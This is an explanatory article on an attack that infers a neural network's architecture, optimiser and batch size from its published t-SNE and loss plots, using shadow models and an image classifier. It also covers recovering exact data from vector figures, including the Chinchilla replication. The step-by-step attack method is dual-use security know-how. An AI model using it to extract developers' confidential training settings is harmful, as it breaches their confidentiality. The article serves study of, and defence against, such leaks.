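# Inferring neural network hyperparameters from published training plots, and defences against it

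## Hyperparameters, training plots and what counts as a side channel

Hyperparameter inference from training plots is an attack on the confidentiality of machine learning models. Developers routinely publish plots of how a neural network trained or how it groups its inputs internally, but often leave out some of its hyperparameters, the choices they made before training began. Someone who has only the plot may still be able to infer them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) described the first attack of this kind in *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words* and tested it on small image classifiers. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from their experiments. They also tried several ways of disguising the plots, but in most cases an attacker who knew about the disguise could get around it.

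Suppose a developer wants a network that sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as truck, frog and ship. She picks a popular architecture, or network design, called ResNet18, which has 18 layers and roughly eleven million adjustable numbers called weights. She also picks an optimiser, the rule that turns the network's errors into changes to its weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight against its error gradient, multiplying every gradient by the same number, while Adam rescales each weight's step using running averages of its recent gradients. Finally, she picks the batch size, the number of photographs the network processes between weight changes. Zhang and colleagues gave each of their models 20,000 training photographs. With that many, a batch size of 64 means 313 changes per pass through the data, and a batch size of 512 means 40.

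Architecture, optimiser and batch size are hyperparameters, which the developer fixes before training. Training then sets the weights. Finding a good combination of hyperparameters takes expertise and many failed runs, so a company might prefer to keep it secret.

For each photograph the classifier outputs ten probabilities. The loss, the usual measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, and one that puts 0.9 on the correct class has a loss of about 0.11. The average over the training photographs is the training loss, and the average over photographs the network never trained on is the test loss. A loss curve plots one or both against training time. Developers publish these curves to show how quickly the loss levelled off and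 whether the model does as well on new data as on its training data.

The other kind of plot is made from the network's internal values. ResNet18's second-to-last layer turns the photograph into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, which the last layer uses to produce the ten probabilities. Embeddings are usually similar for two trucks but not for a truck and a frog. Because people can't see in 512 dimensions, developers reduce the embeddings to two dimensions to plot them.

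### How t-SNE flattens embeddings

The standard tool for the flattening is t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It works in two steps.

The first step measures how similar the embeddings are. Write $h_i$ for the embedding of photograph $i$, and $n$ for the number of photographs. A bell curve centred on $h_i$ turns the distance to each other embedding into a closeness score:

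$$w_{ij} = e^{-\|h_i - h_j\|^2 / (2\sigma_i^2)}$$

The similarity of $j$ as seen from $i$ is this score divided by the sum of $i$'s scores for all the other photographs:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k \neq i} w_{ik}}$$

For a given $i$ these values add up to one, so each is a share: the part of photograph $i$'s total similarity that goes to photograph $j$. The shares need not match in the two directions, so t-SNE averages them:

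$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{i|j} + p_{j|i}}{2n}$$

The width $\sigma_i$ sets how fast similarity fades with distance. The user chooses one perplexity value for the whole plot, and for each photograph the algorithm searches for the width at which $2^{H_i}$ equals that value, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i} \log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the shares. If photograph $i$'s similarity were spread evenly over 30 others and zero for the rest, the perplexity would be exactly 30, so the setting is a rough count of neighbours (30 is a common default). The algorithm finds smaller widths in crowded regions than in sparse ones.

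The second step gives each photograph a point $\ell_i$ in the plane and moves the points until their distances reproduce the similarities as well as they can. Similarity in the plane has a different formula:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \|\ell_i - \ell_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{s \neq t} (1 + \|\ell_s - \ell_t\|^2)^{-1}}$$

The algorithm minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

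$$\sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each pair's term is weighted by $p_{ij}$, so the loss rises a lot when two photographs with close embeddings are placed far apart, but only a little when the distance between two unrelated ones is wrong. The neighbourhoods in a t-SNE plot are therefore fairly reliable, and the gaps between clusters much less so. The formula for $q_{ij}$ widens the gaps further. At a distance of 5 its numerator is 1/26, about 0.04, where a bell curve of unit width would give about 0.000004. A pair with modest similarity can therefore sit far apart in the plane, which lets clusters separate. Both formulas contain only distances, so rotating or mirroring the finished plot makes no difference, and the axes have no units.

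Training plots leave out so much data that it is far from obvious they should still reveal anything about the optimiser. In Zhang and colleagues' default setting, each plot shows 2,000 photographs, which for ResNet18 means reducing about a million numbers to 4,000 coordinates. A loss curve is also coarse, since it shows only averages over thousands of photographs.

### What makes a plot a side channel

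The developer publishes the t-SNE plot to show that her network separates trucks from frogs, and the loss curve to show that training converged. If a reader can also recover the batch size from one of them, that plot is a side channel, meaning something published for another purpose that reveals secret information. The term doesn't apply if the caption states the batch size, because then it isn't secret, or if the figure was made to report the batch size, because then the reader learns it directly.

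The term "side channel" comes from hardware security, where the channel is usually physical. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) surveys attacks that use a chip's power consumption, its electromagnetic emissions, the time a computation takes or the traces it leaves in shared memory caches. Some of these attacks recover more than any plot could reveal. BarraCUDA recovered the weights of convolutional layers from the radio emissions of NVIDIA graphics processors, and Cache Telepathy reconstructed a network's architecture by probing a shared cache. But the attacker has to put a probe near the device or run code on the same machine while the model is running, whereas a plot in a conference paper can be read without access to the hardware, long after the developer has switched the model off.

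Querying a model is the older way to infer its hyperparameters. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh et al. (2017) trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits with varying architectures, optimisers, batch sizes and training data. They discarded those that performed poorly, fed the rest a fixed set of 100 images, and trained a second network to predict each classifier's settings from its outputs. Across 12 attributes, the second network's accuracy averaged 73.4%, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It predicted the optimiser correctly in 71.8% of cases and the batch size in 50.4%, compared with 33.3% for guessing either. Average accuracy fell to 39.5% when the attacker saw only the top predicted class for each image.

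Zhang and colleagues place Binghui Wang and Neil Gong's *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (2018) in the same family, but note that those attackers query the target model and study its outputs, whereas their own attack doesn't interact with the model. A developer can limit queries, charge for them or watch for unusual ones, but has no such control over people looking at a published figure. A later paper on query attacks, *DREAM* (2024), points out that Oh and colleagues' method trains its example models on the same data as the target, which an attacker can rarely obtain. *DREAM* instead looks for features of a model's outputs that hold up across datasets. The attack on plots has a milder version of this data problem, as its threat model shows.

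Stealing hyperparameters also differs from stealing the model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who repeatedly query a commercial service and train a substitute on the answers until it behaves like the original, although its definition of extraction is broad enough to include hyperparameters. Someone who learns that a classifier is a ResNet18 trained with Adam at batch size 128 knows part of how it was built and trained, but has no copy to run. To train their own, they still need data and computing time. Even with the developer's own photographs, they would end up with different weights unless they also matched the random starting point and the order of the images.

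### What the attacker knows

Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker has three things. The first is a screenshot of the plot from a PDF or website, which the attacker may tidy up by cropping out titles and axes or changing the colours. Real attackers could often do better, since some figures come as vector graphics or with the underlying data attached, but anyone can take a screenshot. The second is a list of candidate values for each hyperparameter, such as six possible architectures. The third is knowledge of the distribution of the target's training data, so the attacker can collect other data of the same kind, though not the same photographs. The attacker then trains models on that data with known settings from the candidate lists, and uses those models' plots as labelled examples.

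The attacker cannot query the target model and does not know which photographs the developer used for the t-SNE plot or for the average losses in the loss curve.

The attack chooses from a fixed list of candidates, so its success rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for guessing, which is 16.7% with six architectures and 50% with two optimisers. The attack also cannot answer "none of these". A thief would presumably most want an architecture that a company invented and never described, but that architecture would not be on the list, so the attack would assign its plot to whichever listed architecture looked closest.

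Assuming that the attacker knows the training data is a mild assumption for an academic paper, which normally names a public dataset, but a much stronger one for a company that trains on private data. The procedure also assumes that the attacker knows the settings of the target's plot, because by default the attacker draws example plots with the same settings, including the number of points and the perplexity. The attacker can count the points, at least roughly, but papers do not always state the perplexity, and a screenshot does not show it directly.

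### Who would want to do this

Zhang and colleagues list five uses for the method, and only some are hostile. The most obvious is to copy a competitor's settings and skip the tuning. A company could also check whether a competitor has infringed its proprietary model, using only the competitor's published figures.

The third use is auditing. Research papers tend to describe their models incompletely, and readers may want to check the claims a paper does make. Zhang and colleagues quickly searched four leading security conferences since 2017 and found 37 machine learning papers with public code. Only 13 of the repositories included model weights and hyperparameters of any kind.

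The remaining two uses prepare for other attacks. An adversarial example is an image with small changes that make a classifier mislabel it. An attacker who cannot see inside the target usually designs one on a stand-in model and hopes it also fools the target. The stand-in should work better if it has the target's architecture and optimiser. An attacker who knows the architecture can also judge whether it is worth trying to find out if a particular record was in the training data, because overfitting makes this easier and some architectures overfit more than others.

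An accusation of infringement needs much more certainty than an attacker's choice of a stand-in model, since the attacker loses little if the guess is wrong. Even a correct guess may be weak evidence of infringement. Zhang and colleagues chose their candidate settings because they are popular, so two unrelated companies could easily both train a ResNet18 with Adam.

### A hard case: OpenAI's loss figures

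In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart that looks, at first glance, like a loss curve from its closely guarded training runs. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the loss, measured as log-perplexity, of the company's base models, which are language models after the long first phase of training on text and before any later refinement. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word). This is the same loss the image classifier uses, with tokens in place of classes. It measures prediction error. t-SNE has a setting also called perplexity, but neither quantity is used to calculate the other.

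*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. These correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37% and 40% on the correct token.

Two days after the post, the AI evaluation organisation METR used the loss values for 13 models to draw a conclusion about OpenAI's speed. All the values were measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast.

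An outsider therefore learned something commercially sensitive from a published figure, and OpenAI knew this would happen. Pachocki wrote that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but judged that shared safety standards justified it. This is still not a side channel by the definition above, because he published the numbers to show how pretraining was progressing and METR used them to measure that progress. A competitor might also treat the break in February as a clue to when OpenAI changed its methods. That would be closer to a side-channel inference, though it would yield a date and no hyperparameter.

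OpenAI's chart plots a single value for each finished model against the date of its release or evaluation, so it isn't a training curve either. A training curve follows one model through training, and its shape (how steeply it drops at first, where it bends, how much it jitters) depends on settings such as the optimiser and the batch size. A single value per model doesn't show that shape. Raschka would have liked to see the same values plotted against the amount of computation used in training, which would at least have distinguished gains from better methods from gains due to more computation.

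Very different models can also have similar losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score similarly, and that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little despite being almost three years apart. A reader couldn't tell the models in either pair apart by their loss, let alone work out how OpenAI built them.

Even the reading about pace is open to some doubt. Mowshowitz warns that the chart may not correct for GPT-4o's change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves fewer, harder predictions to average over, so the loss can change even if the model is no better or worse at predicting the text. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its held-out sample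 is small.

Anthropic faced a similar choice that month and made the opposite one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic could do this because it knew which evidence was sensitive. A developer who posts a t-SNE plot of her truck and frog classifier has no such warning, because the plot doesn't visibly show hyperparameters such as batch size.

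## Recovering the numbers behind a published figure

An attacker could infer a batch size from a published plot by first extracting the plotted values, such as the loss at each moment of training, and then working out which hyperparameters would produce them. Zhang and colleagues instead feed the picture straight to an image classifier, which predicts the hyperparameters without extracting the plotted values. Extraction still matters because nobody can infer more from a figure than its file contains, and some files record the data far more precisely than anyone could read it off the page.

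People have long read numbers off plots for innocent reasons, often to compare their own data with someone else's. In *EasyNData*, Uwer (2007) advises asking the plot's author for the data first, though the author may have left physics or lost the files. The old fallback was to print the plot as large as possible, measure each point with a ruler and convert the measurements with a calculator. Uwer's program let users click on the points on screen instead.

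The conversion is simple. On a linear axis, plotting software draws the value $v$ at position

$$u = av + b$$

where $a$ is the number of pixels per unit of loss and $b$ is the position of zero. Two labelled ticks are enough to find both. Suppose the tick for a loss of 0 is 20 pixels above the bottom of the image and the tick for a loss of 2 is at 260 pixels. Then $b$ is 20, $a$ is 120, and a point at 152 pixels has a loss of (152 − 20)/120 = 1.1. On a logarithmic axis the same formula applies to $\log v$.

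### Vector files and screenshots

Many figures in papers are vector graphics, which store instructions for drawing each line and marker at given coordinates. They therefore stay sharp when a reader zooms in, unlike a screenshot, which stores a grid of pixels.

Hamlin (2022), in *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature*, recovered data from a disputed physics article. He converted its pages from PDF to SVG, a vector format written as plain text, and took each point's position from the instruction that drew it. This works even for points completely hidden under others. A raster image doesn't preserve those hidden points, and JPG compression can blur the edges of the visible ones.

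t-SNE plots are crowded enough for this to matter. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 points in an image of 300 by 300 pixels, which leaves 45 pixels per point. They do not state the size of their markers, but a round marker eight pixels wide covers about 50 pixels. Markers of that size would have to overlap even if they were evenly spaced, and t-SNE packs them into clusters.

### The Chinchilla replication

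In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger language model and more training text. They trained over 400 models and used the results to design one called Chinchilla. One of their three methods fitted a formula for a model's final loss $L$, given its number of weights $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

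$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's scatter plots to check this fit. Each dot is one trained model. Its position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the final loss.

Besiroglu et al. (2024) downloaded the PDF of the Chinchilla paper, saved it as SVG, found the group of dots in the SVG code and read off each dot's coordinates and fill colour. They used the axis ticks and labels to convert the coordinates into model size and training compute. The model-size axis had no tick marks, so they assumed that the middle of each printed label marked its value. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens, $D$, so $D$ can also be calculated from a dot's position.

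Recovering the loss took more work. The figure's colour bar covers losses from 2 to 5 on a logarithmic scale, and Besiroglu and colleagues went down it pixel by pixel to match each colour to a loss. The bar has only 256 colours, which limited their precision to about 0.01. The difference in loss between neighbouring colours ranges from about 0.007 at the low end of the scale to 0.018 at the high end.

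They recovered 245 dots and fitted the formula to 240 of them. The five they left out had unusually high losses and had trained on very little text for their size. The new fit differed clearly from the original:

| Fit | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

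For 90% of the runs, the new formula was closer to the recovered losses than the original formula as printed. Much of the discrepancy came from rounding. The original paper rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the term $B/D^{\beta}$ about 13% too large for 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues found the fuller value in comments that Hoffmann and colleagues had left in the paper's downloadable source text.

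Even with the fuller values, the original formula fitted significantly worse than the new one, and its stated uncertainty was implausibly small. In the formula, the best model size grows as the amount of computation raised to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Hoffmann and colleagues put this exponent between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow interval would require about 600,000 training runs, and their own 80% interval was about 0.05 wide. The original formula also implied that about 70 training tokens per weight was best, while the new one implied about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

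The recovered data showed that something was wrong with the fit, but it was the original team who explained why. Their fitting program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, so it stopped before reaching the best fit. Working out how someone produced a figure can therefore be much harder than recovering its data.

### Automatic extraction

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a program that recovers a figure's data without human help. It reads the drawing instructions directly from the PDF, finds the frame around each panel, and treats the text just below and to the left of the frame as tick labels. It then fits both a linear and a logarithmic scale to the ticks, keeps whichever fits better, and converts every marker and line vertex into data values. As a check, it redraws the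 recovered data with the same plotting library and compares the new drawing instructions with the originals.

Sun and Xiao prove a limit on the error in a recovered value $\hat{v}$. Leaving out terms of order $\varepsilon^2$, it is

$$|\hat{v} - v| \le \frac{\Delta}{2|a|} + \varepsilon\left(|v| + \left|\frac{b}{a}\right|\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the smallest step between coordinates that the file can store, and $\varepsilon$ is the relative error in the estimates of $a$ and $b$. The first term is usually tiny. Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, writes marker positions in PDFs to ten decimal places and line vertices to six. Ten decimal places are enough to recover the exact 32-bit number that Matplotlib plotted, if the scale is known precisely enough. The second term is normally much larger because printed tick labels are rounded, and it limits the result to three or four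 significant figures.

They tested the program on figures whose data were available elsewhere. It recovered the markers in a plot of the Planck satellite's 2018 measurements to about one part in a billion. For a line plot of atmospheric carbon dioxide, the error was about 0.05% of the axis range. For a larger set of figures made with various software, the median error was about 0.09%.

The file format affects precision as much as the plotting software does. Sun and Xiao measure the precision of stored coordinates in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of positions that a reader can tell apart along an axis. The last row applies the same measure to a screenshot:

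| Source of the figure | Bits | Distinct positions along an axis |
|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib markers, PDF | 42 | 4 trillion |
| The same PDF converted to SVG | 28 | 270 million |
| Matplotlib, PostScript | 19 | 520,000 |
| R's standard PDF output | 14.5 | 23,000 |
| Screenshot 300 pixels across | 8.2 | 300 |

Besiroglu and colleagues converted the PDF to SVG, which discards some precision. This hardly mattered in their case, because the values they read from the colours were far less precise than the coordinates.

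Sun and Xiao also used the Chinchilla paper, but took their data from a different figure, which plots loss along an ordinary axis. They decoded 115 markers, refitted the formula and obtained an interval for the exponent about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the width Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Imprecise readings are therefore unlikely to explain the wide interval in the 2024 replication. Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by starting each repeat of the fit from the already fitted values. This is consistent with the original team's explanation, since a program that stops early barely moves from its starting point.

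The method needs a vector file, and it leaves a panel uncalibrated if it cannot read at least two tick labels on an axis. A vector file can store hidden points, but Sun and Xiao still list overlapping points among the reasons why individual values disagreed with the reference data. The redrawing check also requires software that reproduces the original's output.

A successful check proves only that the program recovered what the developer plotted. If she smoothed her losses before plotting them, the program returns the smoothed losses, and undoing the smoothing is a separate problem. Sun and Xiao intend their program for checking published science, but it is open source, so an attacker could use it too.

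### The precision of a screenshot

If a loss axis runs from 0 to 2.5 and is 300 pixels tall, each pixel represents about 0.008. Someone who reads the curve to the nearest pixel can be wrong by up to 0.004, even with perfect calibration. That is precise enough to see a loss fall from 2.3 to 0.8, but a wobble of 0.003 late in training could disappear.

At 100 pixels per inch, the same axis would be three inches tall, or 216 points, the unit PDFs use. If the PDF stores line vertices to six decimal places, the smallest step it can record in the loss is about 0.00000001, some 700,000 times smaller than the step one pixel represents.

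A careful reader can locate a line to within less than a pixel, because software usually softens the edges of lines by shading the neighbouring pixels. An attacker with a vector PDF can also zoom in before taking the screenshot. At 1,200 pixels tall, the step between adjacent pixels shrinks to about 0.002.

Horizontal resolution can be more limiting. If a developer records the loss 10,000 times and draws the curve 300 pixels wide, each column of pixels has to show about 33 values. A screenshot then shows the top and bottom of each column's range but loses the order of the values within it. A vector file can keep all the values, unless the plotting software removed some points to save space.

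### What removing the axes hides

Without ticks or labels, the attacker does not know $a$ or $b$ and cannot convert heights into losses. But both numbers are the same for every point on the curve, so they cancel when the attacker compares one drop with another:

$$\frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_2 - v_3} = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{u_2 - u_3}$$

If one network's loss falls from 2.30 to 1.10 and then to 0.80, and another's falls from 1.15 to 0.55 and then to 0.40, the first drop is four times the second in both. Their plots look identical if the software stretches each curve to fill its frame and the axes are removed. The attacker can't tell that one network finished with twice the loss of the other, but they can still see how far through the run the curve bends and how large its jitter is compared with its total fall. If the training and test losses share a frame, they can also see the relative size of the gap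 between the two. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the axes made their attack on loss plots less accurate, but it still did far better than guessing.

An attacker may be able to restore part of the scale from other knowledge. A ten-class network that starts out guessing at random has a loss of about 2.30, so if the plot shows the very start of training, the attacker would know the loss at one height. A second known loss would give both $a$ and $b$. The attacker loses more information if they don't know whether the missing axis was linear or logarithmic, because a logarithmic axis changes the curve's shape. Removing the axes from a t-SNE plot doesn't hinder the attacker, because those axes have no units.

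For the same reason, the limit of three or four significant figures for vector files is less restrictive. On a linear axis, poor calibration makes $a$ and $b$ slightly wrong but cannot change the curve's shape. An attacker who is unsure whether the final loss was 0.800 or 0.801 can still know the relative size of every wobble much more precisely.

Two recent charts posed a similar problem even though both had axes. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gives the pretraining losses of successive Anthropic models, in response to OpenAI's chart. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve — and Says OpenAI's Speed Limit Won't Work* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Even that comparison is rough, because measuring loss on different text can change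 a curve's shape as well as rescale and shift it.

### What an attack on screenshots may miss

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack only on pixel images, which were 300 by 300 for the t-SNE plots and of unstated size for the loss plots. An attacker with a vector file can always convert it to such an image, so having the file can only help. The results may therefore understate what an attacker could learn from a paper's PDF, but nobody has measured by how much.

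Recovering the numbers behind a t-SNE plot could well help an attacker only a little, because much of the extra detail would depend on which photographs the developer picked. Loss curves seem more promising, because their jitter depends partly on the batch size and a coarse screenshot can hide it.

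## How the attack works: shadow models and an image classifier

The attacker trains networks and uses their plots to train an image classifier, which learns how batch size affects a plot, so the attack doesn't require a theory of that connection.

Security researchers call the attacker's own networks shadow models. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced them in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) for a different purpose, finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They reasoned that similar models trained on similar data behave in similar ways, so a pattern learned from models the attacker controls should carry over to one they don't. Zhang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to plots:

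1. List the candidate values of each hyperparameter, such as six architectures, two optimisers and four batch sizes.
2. Collect data of the same kind as the target's and train many shadow models on it, choosing each one's settings at random from the lists.
3. Draw each shadow model's plot in the style of the published one. For a t-SNE plot, this includes using the same number of points and the same perplexity setting.
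4. Label each plot with the shadow model's value for the hyperparameter in question, such as "Adam".
5. Train an image classifier, the attack model, to predict the label from the plot.
6. Feed the published plot to the attack model and take the candidate with the highest probability.

To go after another hyperparameter, the attacker can relabel the same plots and repeat the last two steps.

Choosing the hyperparameters at random is unusual. Shadow models in other attacks are meant to imitate the target, and *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that they often share its architecture. *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker who doesn't know the target's hyperparameters has no obvious way to choose them for the shadow models. The attack on plots avoids this difficulty because its purpose is to infer the hyperparameters, which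 could then help someone set up a membership inference attack.

### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues used three public image collections, each with ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of vehicles and animals, including the trucks and frogs from the earlier example. FashionMNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains digits from photographs of house numbers. The researchers split each collection into four parts with no images in common, two for training and testing the shadow models and two for training and testing the targets.

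For each collection, the experiments used 2,250 shadow models and 750 target models. Every model had 20,000 training images and a random combination of settings. Six architectures, two optimisers and four batch sizes give 48 combinations, so each combination had about 47 shadow models and 16 target models on average. Where possible, the networks started from weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

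The targets in this test resemble each other more than networks from 750 different developers would. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 photographs, so if the two training parts were the same size, each held fewer than 30,000, and two targets would share more than two thirds of their training photographs on average.

Zhang and colleagues discarded models with a test accuracy below 50% (guessing would give 10%), because the plot of a network that failed to train might mostly show that failure. They also tried to make the remaining groups equally accurate. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with Adam averaged 72.5% and those trained with SGD 74.1%, with standard deviations of at most one point. Someone might still be able to infer the optimiser from a network's accuracy alone. If the standard deviations describe individual networks and the accuracies follow a bell curve, the guess would be right nearly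 80% of the time. On the other two collections, the gap was under one point.

Each t-SNE plot shows the embeddings of 2,000 randomly chosen test images as grey points, with no axes or titles. For the loss plots, Zhang and colleagues recorded the average training loss five times per pass through the data and the average test loss once per pass. They drew both curves on the same plot, in different colours, and made versions with and without axes.

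The attack model is a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, separate from the ResNet18s among the targets. Zhang and colleagues trained it further on the shadow models' plots, for 80 passes with t-SNE plots and 40 with loss plots. They ran each experiment ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviations are often about one percentage point, but they may understate the uncertainty. If all ten runs used the same 750 targets, the standard deviations leave out the variation from the choice of targets, which adds a standard error of about 1.5 points at an attack accuracy of 77%.

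### Mixed and fixed settings

In the mixed setting, the attacker doesn't know the target's other hyperparameters. To infer the architecture, for example, the attacker must classify plots from models trained with either optimiser and any of the four batch sizes. In the fixed setting, the attacker already knows the optimiser and batch size, which makes the task easier because fewer things can make two plots differ.

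The attack inferred a model's architecture from CIFAR-10 t-SNE plots with 77.1% accuracy in the mixed setting and 92.8% in the fixed setting, where the attacker already knew the other two hyperparameters. Zhang and colleagues call the fixed setting less realistic, yet their introduction gives the 92.8% without mentioning what the attacker already knew. The mixed figure is the relevant one for someone who has only a published plot.

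The rate for guessing, or chance level, depends on the list of candidates:

| Hyperparameter | Candidates | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet18, ResNet34, ResNet50, MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3, DenseNet121 | 16.7% |
| Architecture family | ResNet, MobileNet, DenseNet | 33.3% |
| Optimiser | Adam, SGD | 50% |
| Batch size | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 25% |
| Batch size, shorter list | 64, 128, 512 | 33.3% |

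An attack accuracy of 70% would be impressive for the architecture but rather weak for the optimiser. For the architecture family, the chance level in the table is too low a baseline. Three of the six architectures are ResNets, so if the researchers drew all six equally often, always answering "ResNet" would be correct half the time. The 85.7% that Zhang and colleagues report for families on CIFAR-10 is better compared with 50%.

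Attack accuracy depends on which candidate values are included, as well as how many. With CIFAR-10 t-SNE plots, dropping 256 from the possible batch sizes raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.4%. Part of the gain comes from random guesses being right more often when there are fewer options, and part presumably from removing a value that was easy to confuse with its neighbours.

### When the right answer is not on the list

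Suppose the developer trained a ResNet101, a deeper relative of ResNet50 that is not among the six candidates. The attack model would still output one of the six, because ordinary classifiers assign every test case to one of the classes they were trained on (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). The answer "ResNet50" would be wrong but still useful to someone who wanted a similar stand-in model.

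A high probability is no guarantee that the answer is on the list. The attack model first gives each candidate a score $s_k$, then converts the scores to probabilities:

$$P_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they can't show that a plot matched every candidate badly. ResNet50 gets a probability of 80% if it scores 4 and the other five architectures score 1, but also if it scores −4 and the others score −7.

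Zhang and colleagues tested the attack only on the six listed architectures. Their "open-world" experiments change the training data, the number of points and the perplexity setting, but not the set of architectures. They argue that the attack should extend to more architecture families because it already separates three of them well. That may be right if the attacker adds the new families to the list and trains shadow models for them, but the attacker can't do this for a family they don't know about.

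In their attack on digit classifiers, Oh and colleagues trained their predictor on classifiers that used SGD or Adam, then tested it on classifiers that used a third optimiser, RMSprop. They didn't score its guesses about the optimiser, which were bound to be wrong because RMSprop wasn't one of its options. Its guesses about the other attributes kept 83% of their usual lead over chance, or 64% when the true batch size was also missing from the options. Leaving out the true value of one hyperparameter can therefore make guesses about others less accurate, though in this experiment most of the lead over chance remained.

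The usual remedy is to let the classifier output "unknown". *SmoothOperator* (2026) does this with a score $S(x)$ for how well the input $x$ fits any known class. The classifier outputs the most probable class if $S(x) \geq \theta$ and "unknown" otherwise. Raising the threshold $\theta$ catches more inputs from unknown classes but also rejects more from known ones. An attacker could choose $\theta$ by training the attack model on five architectures and testing it on plots from the sixth.

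Results from related problems suggest that this would work only partly. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of 17 image generators had made a picture, then mixed in pictures from ten generators it had never seen. They rejected a picture if the top candidate's lead was too small. This method scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means naming every known generator correctly and rejecting every unknown one. It did worst on fine-tuned variants of known generators, which the classifier confidently assigned to a related generator. The ResNet101 would be a similar case.

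Designing a classifier to handle models outside its list can also reduce its accuracy on the listed ones. *LLMmap* (2024) describes a method for identifying a language model from its answers to eight queries. The version designed to handle new models averaged 91% accuracy on the models it had trained on, four percentage points lower than the closed-list version.

### What heat maps show about the attack model

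Zhang and colleagues used Grad-CAM to see which parts of a plot the attack model relied on. A network like ResNet18 turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, coarse grids that record where various patterns occur. If a plot 300 pixels wide is not resized first, the last convolutional layer produces 512 maps of 10 by 10 cells.

To explain the answer "ResNet50", say, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for ResNet50 would change if the value in each cell rose slightly. It averages these changes over each map $v$ to get a single weight $\alpha_v$ for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. With $B^{(v)}_{ij}$ for the value of map $v$ in cell $(i,j)$, the heat in that cell is

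$$M_{ij} = \max\left(0, \sum_v \alpha_v B^{(v)}_{ij}\right)$$

Software then stretches the grid over the plot as a coloured overlay.

On loss plots, the heatmaps mostly highlighted the first ten recorded training losses, which cover two passes through the data. On t-SNE plots, they highlighted scattered clusters for MobileNetV3 and more distinctive features for the ResNets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack model uses the shapes of the clusters and the early part of the loss curve.

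The Grad-CAM maps are limited evidence of what the classifier relies on, because Grad-CAM can highlight parts of a picture that cannot affect the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by training an image classifier with some connections permanently set to zero, so that nothing in the bottom 24% of the picture could reach the output. Grad-CAM still highlighted areas there, because it applies one weight to the whole of each feature map, even if later layers ignore part of it.

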